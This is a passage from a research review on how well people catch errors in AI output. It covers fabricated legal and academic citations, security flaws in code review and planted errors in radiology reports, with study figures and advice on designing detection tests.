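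An explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by almost five points and agreement with correct answers by eleven. It made people more likely to agree in general, but not worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with correct ones by six, so they helped people tell the two apart.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, so invented references could have a very different effect. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, participants who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to click.

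Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes it about half. In another, it claimed that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. These errors are blatant, but participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

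There were only three such questions, and the researchers found the contradictions in the model's output rather than varying them, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the rate of agreement is strikingly high. Researchers cannot safely assume that nearly everyone will catch a blatant error in the middle of a fluent paragraph, even though they often treat blatant errors as an easy attention check.

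The pattern also appeared with a real AI system, not just a fictitious one with prepared answers. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people worked with ChatGPT. Its first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it.

### What evaluators and users report

Qualitative studies help explain how good wording hides an error, but they can't measure how often it does. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics judged answers from several chatbots over three rounds, and two others analysed their judgements. All five were on the research team. The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality, and one complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. They rarely objected to irrelevant material. Asked to plan a trip to Japan in mid-May, one chatbot suggested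 three cherry blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the trees would usually have finished flowering.

One of their main examples is less convincing. The researchers asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes UNESCO had supposedly made in this field, and none of the evaluators objected. Oliveira and colleagues regard this as the evaluators accepting speculation, but an evaluator could reasonably have thought that Gemini had got the main point right. The evaluators also didn't see versions of an answer that differed only in length. The study therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that length conceals errors.

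In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026), 63 computer-engineering students described AI errors they had met and how they recognised them. Slightly more than half of the usable comments on recognising errors mentioned judging the answer directly, for example as illogical, inconsistent or too general. The rest mentioned some kind of checking. Some students said that overlong explanations and "big words" made them suspicious, which is the opposite of what Steyvers and colleagues observed. Both findings can be true, because people may name excessive length as a warning sign when asked to reflect and still trust a longer answer more when they are reading one.

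Students can report only the errors they discovered. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the people who had encountered AI falsehoods named poor quality as the main sign of one, and another participant hadn't noticed any but couldn't rule out having been affected. Such accounts probably contain too many blatant errors and too few plausible ones, so probes built from them would be too easy. The most useful accounts come from people who checked, such as the student who found invented facts in a scientist's biography only after looking them up online, or the one whose code looked correct but failed when tested.

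### What a probe writer has to hold constant

To compare plausible with absurd errors, researchers should vary only the false claim and keep the length, tone, expressed confidence and topic the same. For example, they could take the sentence "Napoleon was about 1.69 metres tall" and change the number to 1.63 for a plausible error or 2.18 for an absurd one. To test the effect of a sensational tone as well, they can write all three versions, including the true one, in both a neutral and a sensational tone. If only the false versions are sensational, readers may learn during the test that sensational answers are false. Explanations and sources should also accompany correct items as often as errors.

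Presentation affects people's judgments enough to matter here. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, agreement with wrong answers changed by five to fourteen points depending on whether the answer had an explanation, sources or a contradiction. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the gap between slight and gross falsehoods was 23 points. The two experiments used different measures, so the comparison is rough, but if the plausible errors in a test also had longer and more confident explanations, the test could exaggerate the gap considerably.

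A change in presentation can also look like a loss of skill. Suppose researchers test people before and after a year of using AI, but draw the second set of probes from a newer model that writes longer, more confident answers. People may then accept more errors in the second test even though they know as much as before. Matched correct items would help reveal this.

Even when the sentence stays the same, a falsehood can be plausible for more than one reason. A height of 1.63 metres for Napoleon is close to the truth and also fits the legend that he was short. A height of 1.75 metres is equally far from the truth but contradicts the legend, so comparing the two would separate the effect of closeness to the truth from that of popular belief.

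## What does catching a fabricated citation show?

As in the Mont Blanc example, people catch a citation to a nonexistent work mostly by looking it up. Catching one therefore shows that they checked, but much less about how well they know the subject.

### Four ways for a citation to be wrong

Some other citation errors do take knowledge to catch. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" A researcher could plant four different errors in a text that cites this case.

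| Probe | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A work that does not exist | "Dunmore v. Pan-Coastal Airways (2021)", an invented case | A lookup |
| A real work with wrong details | *Mata v. Avianca*, with the year 2019 and a court in Boston | A careful lookup that compares every detail |
| A real work that does not say what the text claims | *Mata v. Avianca*, as proof that lawyers may not use ChatGPT | Reading the decision |
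| A real quotation, altered | "a fake opinion is not 'binding law'" | Comparing the wording with the original |

A lookup usually settles whether a work exists, but it can mislead. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, describes an invented paper whose identifier leads to a real but unrelated one. A reader who only clicks the link may conclude that the cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that apparently don't exist but are listed because other papers cite them.

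Wrong details take more patience to catch. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked AI-generated references against each paper's official record, comparing the title, first author, year and journal. This check can still miss errors in the rest of the author list. One of Ansari's examples cites a real paper with the right first author but leaves out two of the other authors and adds someone who didn't write it. The citation also names the wrong conference, which a careful lookup would reveal.

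Neither kind of lookup shows whether a work supports the claim it is cited for. The statement that *Mata* forbids lawyers to use ChatGPT will look right to someone who knows only that the case involved ChatGPT and ended in sanctions. To reject it, a reader has to open the decision and understand that the judge punished the lawyers over the invented cases.

Catching an altered quotation takes less understanding, because a word search will expose it, but someone still has to find and open the original. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the original rulings or misrepresented them.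 Professional writers make the same mistake. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality.

### Less checking or less understanding?

If people start catching a smaller share of unsupported claims, they may be opening fewer sources or understanding less of what they read. Also testing the same people with invented references can help separate these two causes. In the made-up example below, everyone who looks up an invented reference recognises that it is invented.

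| | Share who check | Share of checkers who see that the source doesn't support the claim | Invented references caught | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a year of AI use | 60% | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Afterwards, if people check half as often | 30% | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Afterwards, if people understand half as much | 60% | 40% | 60% | 24% |

The detection rate for unsupported claims falls to 24% in both cases. Only the last row shows deskilling in the subject itself, and a study that planted only invented references would not detect it.

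The example assumes that people check both kinds of citation equally often. But looking up a title takes seconds and reading a court decision may take an hour, so people short of time could stop reading sources long before they stop looking up titles. Recording which sources each participant opens is safer than relying on that assumption. Comparing only the people who opened a source can still mislead, because they may be more careful than the rest. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone the relevant pages of the source next to the claim. Then nobody can miss an error because they didn't look for the source, although they may still skim it.

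Some experts will also catch an unsupported claim from memory. A lawyer who knows *Mata* well would object to the claim about ChatGPT without looking it up. Catching the error this way shows knowledge, but it depends on whether the researchers happened to choose a source the lawyer knows.

### When participants cannot search

Some studies give participants no search tool, either to keep conditions equal or to stop them from asking another AI system. A fabricated citation in such a study can't test whether people look up references, because participants can only judge whether the citation looks right and whether they would expect to have heard of the work if it existed.

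Familiarity with the field may help less than expected. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references name real researchers, they tend to name prominent ones, who have 68.8% more publications than the researchers credited in comparable real references. A specialist may recognise the name and check less carefully. The invented references found in a large audit of biomedical papers also fitted the papers' topics and credited real researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references the auditors checked were invented, and all 18 closely matched its narrow surgical subject.

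The way a reference looks can help show whether it is real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a program that sorted real from invented references using only features of the reference text, such as the number of authors, which tended to be lower in invented references. The program reached an AUC of 0.876, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen invented reference as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one 87.6% of the time. Under the model behind d′, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6. On references from AI models it had not seen in training, the AUC was 0.834, or a d′ of about 1.4.

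Both values are higher than the 1.32 that readers reached on grossly false answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment. A participant who had learned these surface features could therefore do well without knowing the field or checking anything. It is unclear whether people use such features, and this probably also depends on which system invented the references. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025) found that Copilot's inventions were relatively easy to spot at a glance because they followed a repetitive pattern, while ChatGPT and Gemini tended to mix real and invented details.

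### What lawyers and reviewers have let through

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would give people a search tool and a list of real and invented references, and count how many of each they mark as wrong. The closest result comes from the study in which experts rarely noticed false citation details until they had a list of error types to look for. Most of the other evidence comes from errors that people let through in their ordinary work.

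Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 with licensed lawyers. Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. Charlotin lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that don't exist.

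New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Queen and Zou (2026) provide some independent support for that in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent any, although some still do. The decline therefore doesn't show that lawyers check more, because if AI systems invent fewer cases, fewer fake ones will reach the courts even if lawyers check less than before.

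Reviewers at AI conferences have also passed invented references. Ansari analysed 100 of them from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, where three to five experts review each paper. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, supplied the data. It scanned 4,841 accepted papers, so about 1.1% contained at least one invented reference that it could identify. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three major language-processing conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half were from EMNLP 2025.

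The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Ansari cites an analysis that found over 50 invented references in submissions to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. Reviewers had rated some of these papers 8 out of 10, but the papers were still under review and may not have been accepted. Outside AI research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed invented references at the main American conference on computing education rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

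Ansari argues that the NeurIPS references got through because each one combined several kinds of deception, such as an invented title with a working link. A simpler explanation is that many reviewers never checked the reference lists. Two of the 100 references that passed review were unfinished templates, one of which listed "Firstname Lastname" as an author. Ansari also grades the types of invention from trivial to very hard to detect, but these grades are his own judgement. The collection contains only references that passed review, so we can't tell from it which types reviewers catch more often.

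### Why these counts give no detection rate

These counts leave out the errors that people caught earlier. Nobody recorded how many other invented references the NeurIPS reviewers and authors removed before publication. They would have caught 90% if they had removed 900, but only 9% if they had removed ten.

Charlotin's database includes only cases where a court addressed an invented citation. It therefore leaves out the invented citations that lawyers looked up, couldn't find and deleted, as well as those that neither the judge nor the opposing side caught.

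This also distorts the mix of errors. LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analysed 3,609 documented errors in court filings and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). These percentages don't show that lawyers let through twice as many invented cases as misrepresented ones, because a court can establish that a case doesn't exist much more easily than that a lawyer misread one. Zhao and colleagues believe that in science, real sources that don't support the claim are a more common problem than invented ones, though they didn't measure this.

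Their own study comes closest to giving a rate. To estimate how many of 111 million references were invented, they compared the share they couldn't match to any known work with the share before ChatGPT. They estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, got past its moderators. But the moderators don't systematically check references. They reject whole papers, often for other faults, so the remaining 21.2% doesn't measure how many invented references they noticed.

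Zhao and colleagues also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references through to publication. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' invented references. Authors, reviewers and editors together removed about 15%, some perhaps only because the authors shortened the text. This is fairly strong evidence that journals do little to remove invented references. It doesn't show whether reviewers looked for them, and it leaves out the ones that authors caught before posting the preprint.

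The researchers who let invented references through had published less than others in the same field (62.1% less on arXiv). Zhao and colleagues suggest that inexperienced researchers know the literature less well and find it harder to spot a false reference. But inexperienced researchers may also use AI more, in which case their papers would contain more invented references even if they checked them as carefully as others do.

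### What people say they check

Surveys can reach people whose checking leaves no record, but they depend on what people report. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 and asked them, in one open question, whether they check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Only 25% mentioned comparing the results with other sources, although others may do so without mentioning it.

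These answers are about AI output in general, from recipes to work reports, and no survey question was specifically about citations. Nobody observed what the respondents do, either. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never clicked on a source. That finding doesn't contradict the survey, because the people and tasks were different, but it is a reason not to treat reported checking as a measure of behaviour.

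Another 11% of the respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That habit would catch a citation to "Firstname Lastname" but not a well-formed reference to a paper that might exist. Kelley and colleagues make a similar point about errors that are hard to spot.

Some respondents said they had checked AI results at first but stopped as they came to trust them. In a skill test, people who had stopped checking would catch fewer invented references even if their skills had not declined.

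## How well do people spot logic bugs and security flaws in code?

Running a program is as simple as checking whether a cited work exists, and it exposes some errors immediately, but a program can run, give the right results and still be unsafe. In the two code-review experiments that most directly measured how well people spot security flaws, 3% to 65% of reviewers found the flaw before being told to look for one, depending on the flaw.

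### One function, three possible defects

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a function that lets customers read the first lines of a report, up to 100 lines. The reports are in a folder called "reports", and customers must not read any other files. The system writes this in Python:

```python
def read_report(path, count):
    if count > 100:
        return "Too many lines"
    if not leads_into(path, "/reports"):
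        return "Not allowed"
    with open(path) as file:
        return file.readlines()[:count]
```

The customer chooses `path`, the location of the file, and `count`, the number of lines. The function refuses requests for more than 100 lines. It then uses a helper called `leads_into`, which works out where the path actually leads, and refuses any file outside the folder. A researcher could plant any of these defects:

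| Planted defect | What still works | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The colon after `count > 100` is missing | Nothing, because Python won't run the code | Running it |
| `count >= 100` replaces `count > 100` | Every request except one for exactly 100 lines | Testing the edge case |
| The helper checks only how the path begins | Every request an ordinary customer would make | Thinking about misuse |

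People can catch the missing colon without reading the code, but catching the wrong boundary takes careful reading or a well-chosen test. A tester who asks for 10 lines and then for 500 gets the right response both times, so these tests miss the error.

The path check is harder to review because there is more than one way to write a file's location, and a path can begin with the right folder's name and still lead out of that folder. A tester who asks for a file in another folder gets a refusal and may conclude that the check works. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to imagine a customer writing a path to fool the check.

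### Requirements nobody stated

An ordinary bug makes a program do something other than what the programmer asked for, so comparing the program with the request will expose it. A program with a security flaw often does everything the programmer asked for but also allows something else. It passes ordinary tests because they cover only what ordinary users do. To find the flaw, the reviewer has to think of a requirement nobody stated, such as that a file path check must withstand someone trying to bypass it.

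AI systems can introduce a security flaw while following instructions. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o repeatedly revise secure programs. When they asked it to make one program faster without changing what the program did, its first revision removed the bounds checks, which keep a program from reading or writing outside its own area of memory.

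The function above already has a flaw of this kind, before anyone plants one. The programmer set a limit of 100 lines but didn't mention negative numbers. A customer who asks for −1 lines passes the first check, because −1 is less than 100. In Python, `[:-1]` means every line except the last, so the customer can read almost all of a report of any length.

### Two flaws with the same cause

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) planted a very similar flaw. They asked 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The version given to 66 of them accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could enter a negative number and gain an unintended benefit.

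The other 80 reviewed a version that was open to SQL injection. It pasted the user's input straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in part of a command and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent both flaws by checking what the user enters before the program uses it. At first, the researchers did not tell the reviewers that the study was about security.

| | SQL injection (80 reviewers) | Unchecked number (66 reviewers) |
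|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, because its text gives 14 of 66 as 18% instead of 21%. The paper also describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate was about three times as high.

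The researchers attribute the difference to how well known the attack is. SQL injection appears in textbooks, and the reviewers who found it mostly said that it is common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Those who found the unchecked number more often said that they routinely check a function's inputs. A reviewer can catch SQL injection by recognising a well-known pattern, without working out how someone could misuse the program. A skill test that planted only SQL injection could therefore miss a decline in people's ability to work out less familiar attacks.

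### Telling reviewers to look for security

After the first review, the researchers in this experiment told reviewers that the study was about security, asked about their knowledge of security, and then warned them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 then found it, as did 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. No comparison group reviewed the code again without a warning, so some of these finds may be due to the second reading. Eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

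A later experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of instructions more cleanly by randomly assigning 150 reviewers to different instructions before they read 160 lines of Java for registering users. All reviewers were told to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. The code contained two planted flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

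| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A short instruction raised detection of both flaws by about 40 percentage points, and the average detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. The paper reports that reviewers who received the instruction, with or without a checklist, were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is again a ratio of odds. The checklists made no significant further difference, even though both included items that pointed to the planted flaws. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the checklists.

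The reviewers' own explanations suggest that they missed the two flaws for different reasons. Those who had no security instruction most often said they missed MD5 because they lacked knowledge or experience, and missed the logged password because they were focusing on other aspects of the code. The only person in that group who found the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging such information. An instruction can direct people's attention, but it doesn't give them the knowledge that MD5 is broken, although one reviewer with a checklist did look that up.

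The effect of the instruction is larger than any difference that the skill-loss studies found, so researchers who mention security in the first test but not in the second could easily mistake the drop in detection for deskilling. If they leave the instruction out of both tests, the detection rate may start too low to show a decline, since only one reviewer in 33 found the logged password without it.

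Whether to give the instruction depends on what the researchers want to know. Giving it brings the test closer to measuring whether people can find a flaw when they try. Otherwise, the test measures whether people think about security without being prompted, much as Winograd and Johnston's circus stories first measured whether children would comment without being asked.

Neither experiment reports false alarms, so we can't calculate d′ or rule out that the instruction only made reviewers more willing to object. The experiments also predate the wide use of AI coding assistants, and the researchers wrote the code themselves. Reviewers may treat code differently if they know an AI system wrote it.

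### Code that people write with an assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early experiment on AI and code security, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people short programming tasks, one of which was to write a function that opens files only inside a permitted folder. Of the 47, 33 could use an assistant based on Codex and 14 worked without it. On four of the five tasks analyzed, the people with the assistant wrote insecure code more often. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. The experiment didn't measure whether people catch planted flaws.

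The insecure programs don't show how often people caught the assistant's errors. Participants asked the assistant different questions and received different code, so the number of flawed suggestions varied from person to person. Some flaws also came from the participants themselves or from websites.

The result may not hold for newer systems either. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and checked the programs for five common weaknesses. Security did not differ significantly among the three groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they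 could have missed a smaller one. This experiment, too, measured the code that people submitted.

Two other experiments came closer to a probe test by controlling what the assistant suggested. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers, in which those with a deliberately corrupted tool were more likely to write insecure code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, in which Serafini and colleagues gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers. The developers often accepted insecure suggestions such as MD5, but did so less often when the researchers added security prompts and guidelines.

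Bappy and colleagues observed professional developers dealing with natural errors. They interviewed 15 developers about security, and 14 of them then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug, whichever they chose. Security did not come up in any of the task descriptions or in any participant's first request to the AI. Two of the 14 caught security problems that nobody had mentioned.

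One developer was working on a function for updating user profiles. She noticed that the AI's code took the user's identity from the request and never checked it, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other finished fixing a bug and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. Gemini's answer included the risk of attacks that overload the service, which he said he hadn't thought of. Asking was sensible, but it shows less about his own ability to find the problem. In a skill test, researchers would need to decide in advance whether a problem found with the AI's help counts as a catch.

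The participants did different tasks and Gemini wrote new code in each session, so two in 14 is not a detection rate. Even if they had all faced the same flaw, that result would fit a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The low number is more striking because one might expect the interviews to make people more alert to security. On the other hand, one participant who was satisfied with the AI's output said he wouldn't have been in his actual job.

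### A wrong description or a wrong verdict

An AI system that reviews code can describe correctly what the code does and still be wrong about whether it is safe. For the faulty path check, it might write, "The function checks that the path begins with the reports folder, so customers can't read other files." Because the description is accurate, a reader who thinks about it could object to the false conclusion without studying the code. If the system instead wrote, incorrectly, that the function works out where the path leads, the reader would have to look at the code to discover the error.

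Some evidence on this distinction comes from video games. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, had 276 people look for visual defects, such as missing textures, in screenshots. In some cases they also saw GPT-4o's description of the scene and its assessment of what was wrong. The table shows their average accuracy, measured as the share of available points they scored.

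| What the AI got wrong | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| Verdict | 32.2% | 20.3% |
| Verdict, but with a correct description | 37.0% | 51.7% |
| Both description and verdict | 30.6% | 9.8% |
| All other cases | 41.3% | 68.0% |

Accuracy fell by about two thirds when the AI's description and verdict were both wrong, but people did better with the AI than without it when only the verdict was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an accurate description lets people override a wrong verdict.

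That conclusion is plausible, but it probably depends on very few screenshots. GPT-4o's verdicts were correct 97.1% of the time. If that rate applies to all 800 test cases, only about 23 verdicts were wrong. The figures for all wrong verdicts are consistent with about three quarters of those cases also having a wrong description, which leaves about six in which only the verdict was wrong.

The scores also don't show how often people rejected the AI's error. Participants earned points for naming the right defects, with partial credit possible when a screenshot contained two. Someone who disagreed with the AI but named another wrong defect scored nothing. To use this distinction in a code-review test, researchers would need to record separately whether people reject the description, reject the verdict, and find the flaw.

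### Are people who find ordinary bugs better at finding security flaws?

The abilities to find logic bugs and security flaws are probably somewhat related, because a reviewer who can't follow what a program does will struggle to find either. But finding a security flaw also requires imagining how someone might misuse the program, and often knowing particular facts, such as that MD5 is broken. A high score on ordinary bugs, like those in the quiz Shen and Tamkin gave to programmers learning a new library, may therefore be a poor predictor of how well someone finds security flaws.

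The 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in the same people, although only as a side question. Besides the security flaw, the code contained an ordinary bug, a corner case that the program handled wrongly. The researchers added it to check that reviewers were making an effort, and 76 of the 146 found it. There was no significant relationship between finding the bug and finding the security flaw.

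This is weak evidence that the skills are unrelated. After adjustment for other differences between the reviewers, those who had found the bug had about 1.4 times the odds of finding the flaw. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 4.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderately negative relationship to a strong positive one.

Each person also had only one bug and one security flaw to find, and a single item is a poor measure of skill. If finding any one error had a correlation of 0.4 with the skill behind it, finding the bug and finding the flaw would have a correlation of only 0.16, even if both depended on exactly the same skill. A study of 146 people would detect a correlation that small only about half the time. The bug may also have distracted people from the flaw, as it did the eight who mistook it for the flaw, and that would make the relationship look weaker than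 it is.

Studies have found mixed results on whether experience helps people spot flaws. Oliveira and colleagues gave developers puzzles about short pieces of Java, some of which contained a blind spot, a library feature that programmers easily misuse in an unsafe way (*The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development*, 2022). Neither expertise nor experience predicted which of the 109 developers would spot the blind spots (*Worrisome Patterns in Developers*, 2021). In a later version with Python, people with better long-term recall did better, but short-term memory made no difference.

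Other kinds of experience seem to help. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers who frequently reviewed code, or who said they considered vulnerabilities when writing it, were more likely to find the flaw. Jost and colleagues found that general programming experience improved the security of the code people wrote, but someone who writes safe functions by habit can still miss an unsafe one in someone else's program.

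Nobody seems to have tested the same people on a larger set of ordinary bugs and security flaws in AI-written code and compared their scores on the two. That comparison would be difficult because the distinction is not always clear. In Bappy and colleagues' debugging task, a program saved every upload to the same temporary location, so two people uploading at the same time could receive each other's files. A reviewer who reports only that files get mixed up has found the bug but may not have realised that it exposes private data.

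## Which errors do clinicians and other professionals miss?

Researchers have tested radiologists by having the same people look for many errors of several kinds. Nobody seems to have tested programmers this way. In the most detailed of these studies, twelve radiologists missed about a third of the errors that researchers planted in written reports. They missed 27% of the left-right confusions and 45% of a mixed group that included wrong dates and units. In other studies, doctors did much worse when the error was an AI system's recommendation.

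### Proofreading radiology reports

Gertz and colleagues (2024) tested whether radiologists and GPT-4 could catch planted errors in a set of 200 radiology reports. The senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and GPT-4 caught 82.7%. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result as GPT-4 matching human readers. We can't tell from these overall rates which errors the radiologists missed.

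*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates for each kind of error. Clinicians planted errors in emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Twelve radiologists then each read 100 reports, 50 of which contained a total of 64 errors.

The errors were of five kinds. An omission leaves out a word or a finding, as when the impression reads "normal study" although the findings mention thickened sinuses. An insertion is a wrong word, such as "abnormal" for "normal". The spelling errors were Chinese characters easily confused when typing by sound. A side confusion mixes up left and right, as when a bone fragment is next to the left little finger in the findings but next to the right little finger in the impression. The other errors included wrong dates, image numbers and units, as when a 1.2 cm liver lesion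 becomes 1.2 mm in the impression.

The table shows what each reader caught. Attendings are qualified specialists, and residents are still in specialist training.

| Reader | Omission (12 errors) | Insertion (8) | Spelling (14) | Side confusion (18) | Other (12) | All (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior 1 | 75% | 75% | 64% | 83% | 67% | 73% |
| Senior 2 | 67% | 88% | 57% | 78% | 75% | 72% |
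| Attending 1 | 75% | 63% | 57% | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Attending 2 | 67% | 50% | 71% | 78% | 50% | 66% |
| Resident 1 | 42% | 50% | 64% | 39% | 8% | 41% |
| Resident 2 | 42% | 50% | 50% | 28% | 17% | 36% |
| Senior 3 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 83% | 94% |
| Senior 4 | 67% | 88% | 86% | 94% | 83% | 84% |
| Attending 3 | 67% | 50% | 57% | 100% | 58% | 70% |
| Attending 4 | 58% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 83% | 69% |
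| Resident 3 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 83% | 33% | 53% |
| Resident 4 | 42% | 38% | 50% | 78% | 33% | 52% |
| All twelve | 62% | 63% | 65% | 73% | 55% | 65% |

The last row combines the paper's counts, which are slightly inconsistent. Attending 1's catches for each kind of error add up to 41, but the paper's total is 44. Resident 4's rate for omissions is 25% in the abstract and 42% in the table, and only 42% fits that resident's total.

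Two residents caught 39% and 28% of the side confusions, while the other two caught 83% and 78%. The two who caught more were in a second group of six readers, whom the researchers compared with an AI model that had first seen six sample reports, including one with a side confusion. It is unclear from the paper whether the radiologists in this group also saw the samples.

If they did, the sample may have prompted them to compare left and right, much as the security instruction directed code reviewers' attention. The second group as a whole caught 85% of the side confusions, compared with 61% in the first group, but it caught hardly any more omissions (63% compared with 61%). The people in the second group may also have been better at this.

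Experience helped more with some kinds of error than others. Seniors caught 77% of the spelling errors and residents caught 54%, a gap of 23 points. Seniors also caught 77% of the mixed group of date, number and unit errors, but residents caught only 23%, a gap of 54 points. Noticing that centimetres have turned into millimetres takes little medical knowledge, so the seniors may mainly have known better where reports tend to go wrong. Seniors and residents alike raised only two to five false alarms per 100 reports, so the gap isn't explained by seniors being more willing to flag errors.

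All these rates are rough because each reader faced only 8 to 18 errors of each kind. For the resident who caught 39% of the side confusions, the 95% interval runs from 18% to 64%. Shen and colleagues call the comparisons between kinds of error exploratory. Readers of the same rank also caught different errors. Attending 1 and Attending 2 had nearly the same overall rate, but their agreement on individual errors was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

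Other studies of this type found quite different rates. Shen and colleagues cite one on head CT reports in which human readers caught between 33% and 69% of the factual errors, compared with 89.3% for the seniors in the study by Gertz and colleagues.

The mix of planted errors also differed from the mix in ordinary reports. When Shen and colleagues ran an AI model on 800 real reports, it correctly flagged 117 with errors. Omissions were the most common kind, with 56, and side confusions the rarest, with six. In the planted set, side confusions were the most common. Readers caught them more often than any other kind, so the planted set probably made the readers look somewhat better than an ordinary mix would have.

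These studies tested proofreading by asking radiologists to find errors in reports. The radiologists could find most of the planted errors by comparing one part of the text with another. No AI system had recommended anything to them, so the results don't show how well they would resist wrong advice from one.

### Following a wrong suggestion

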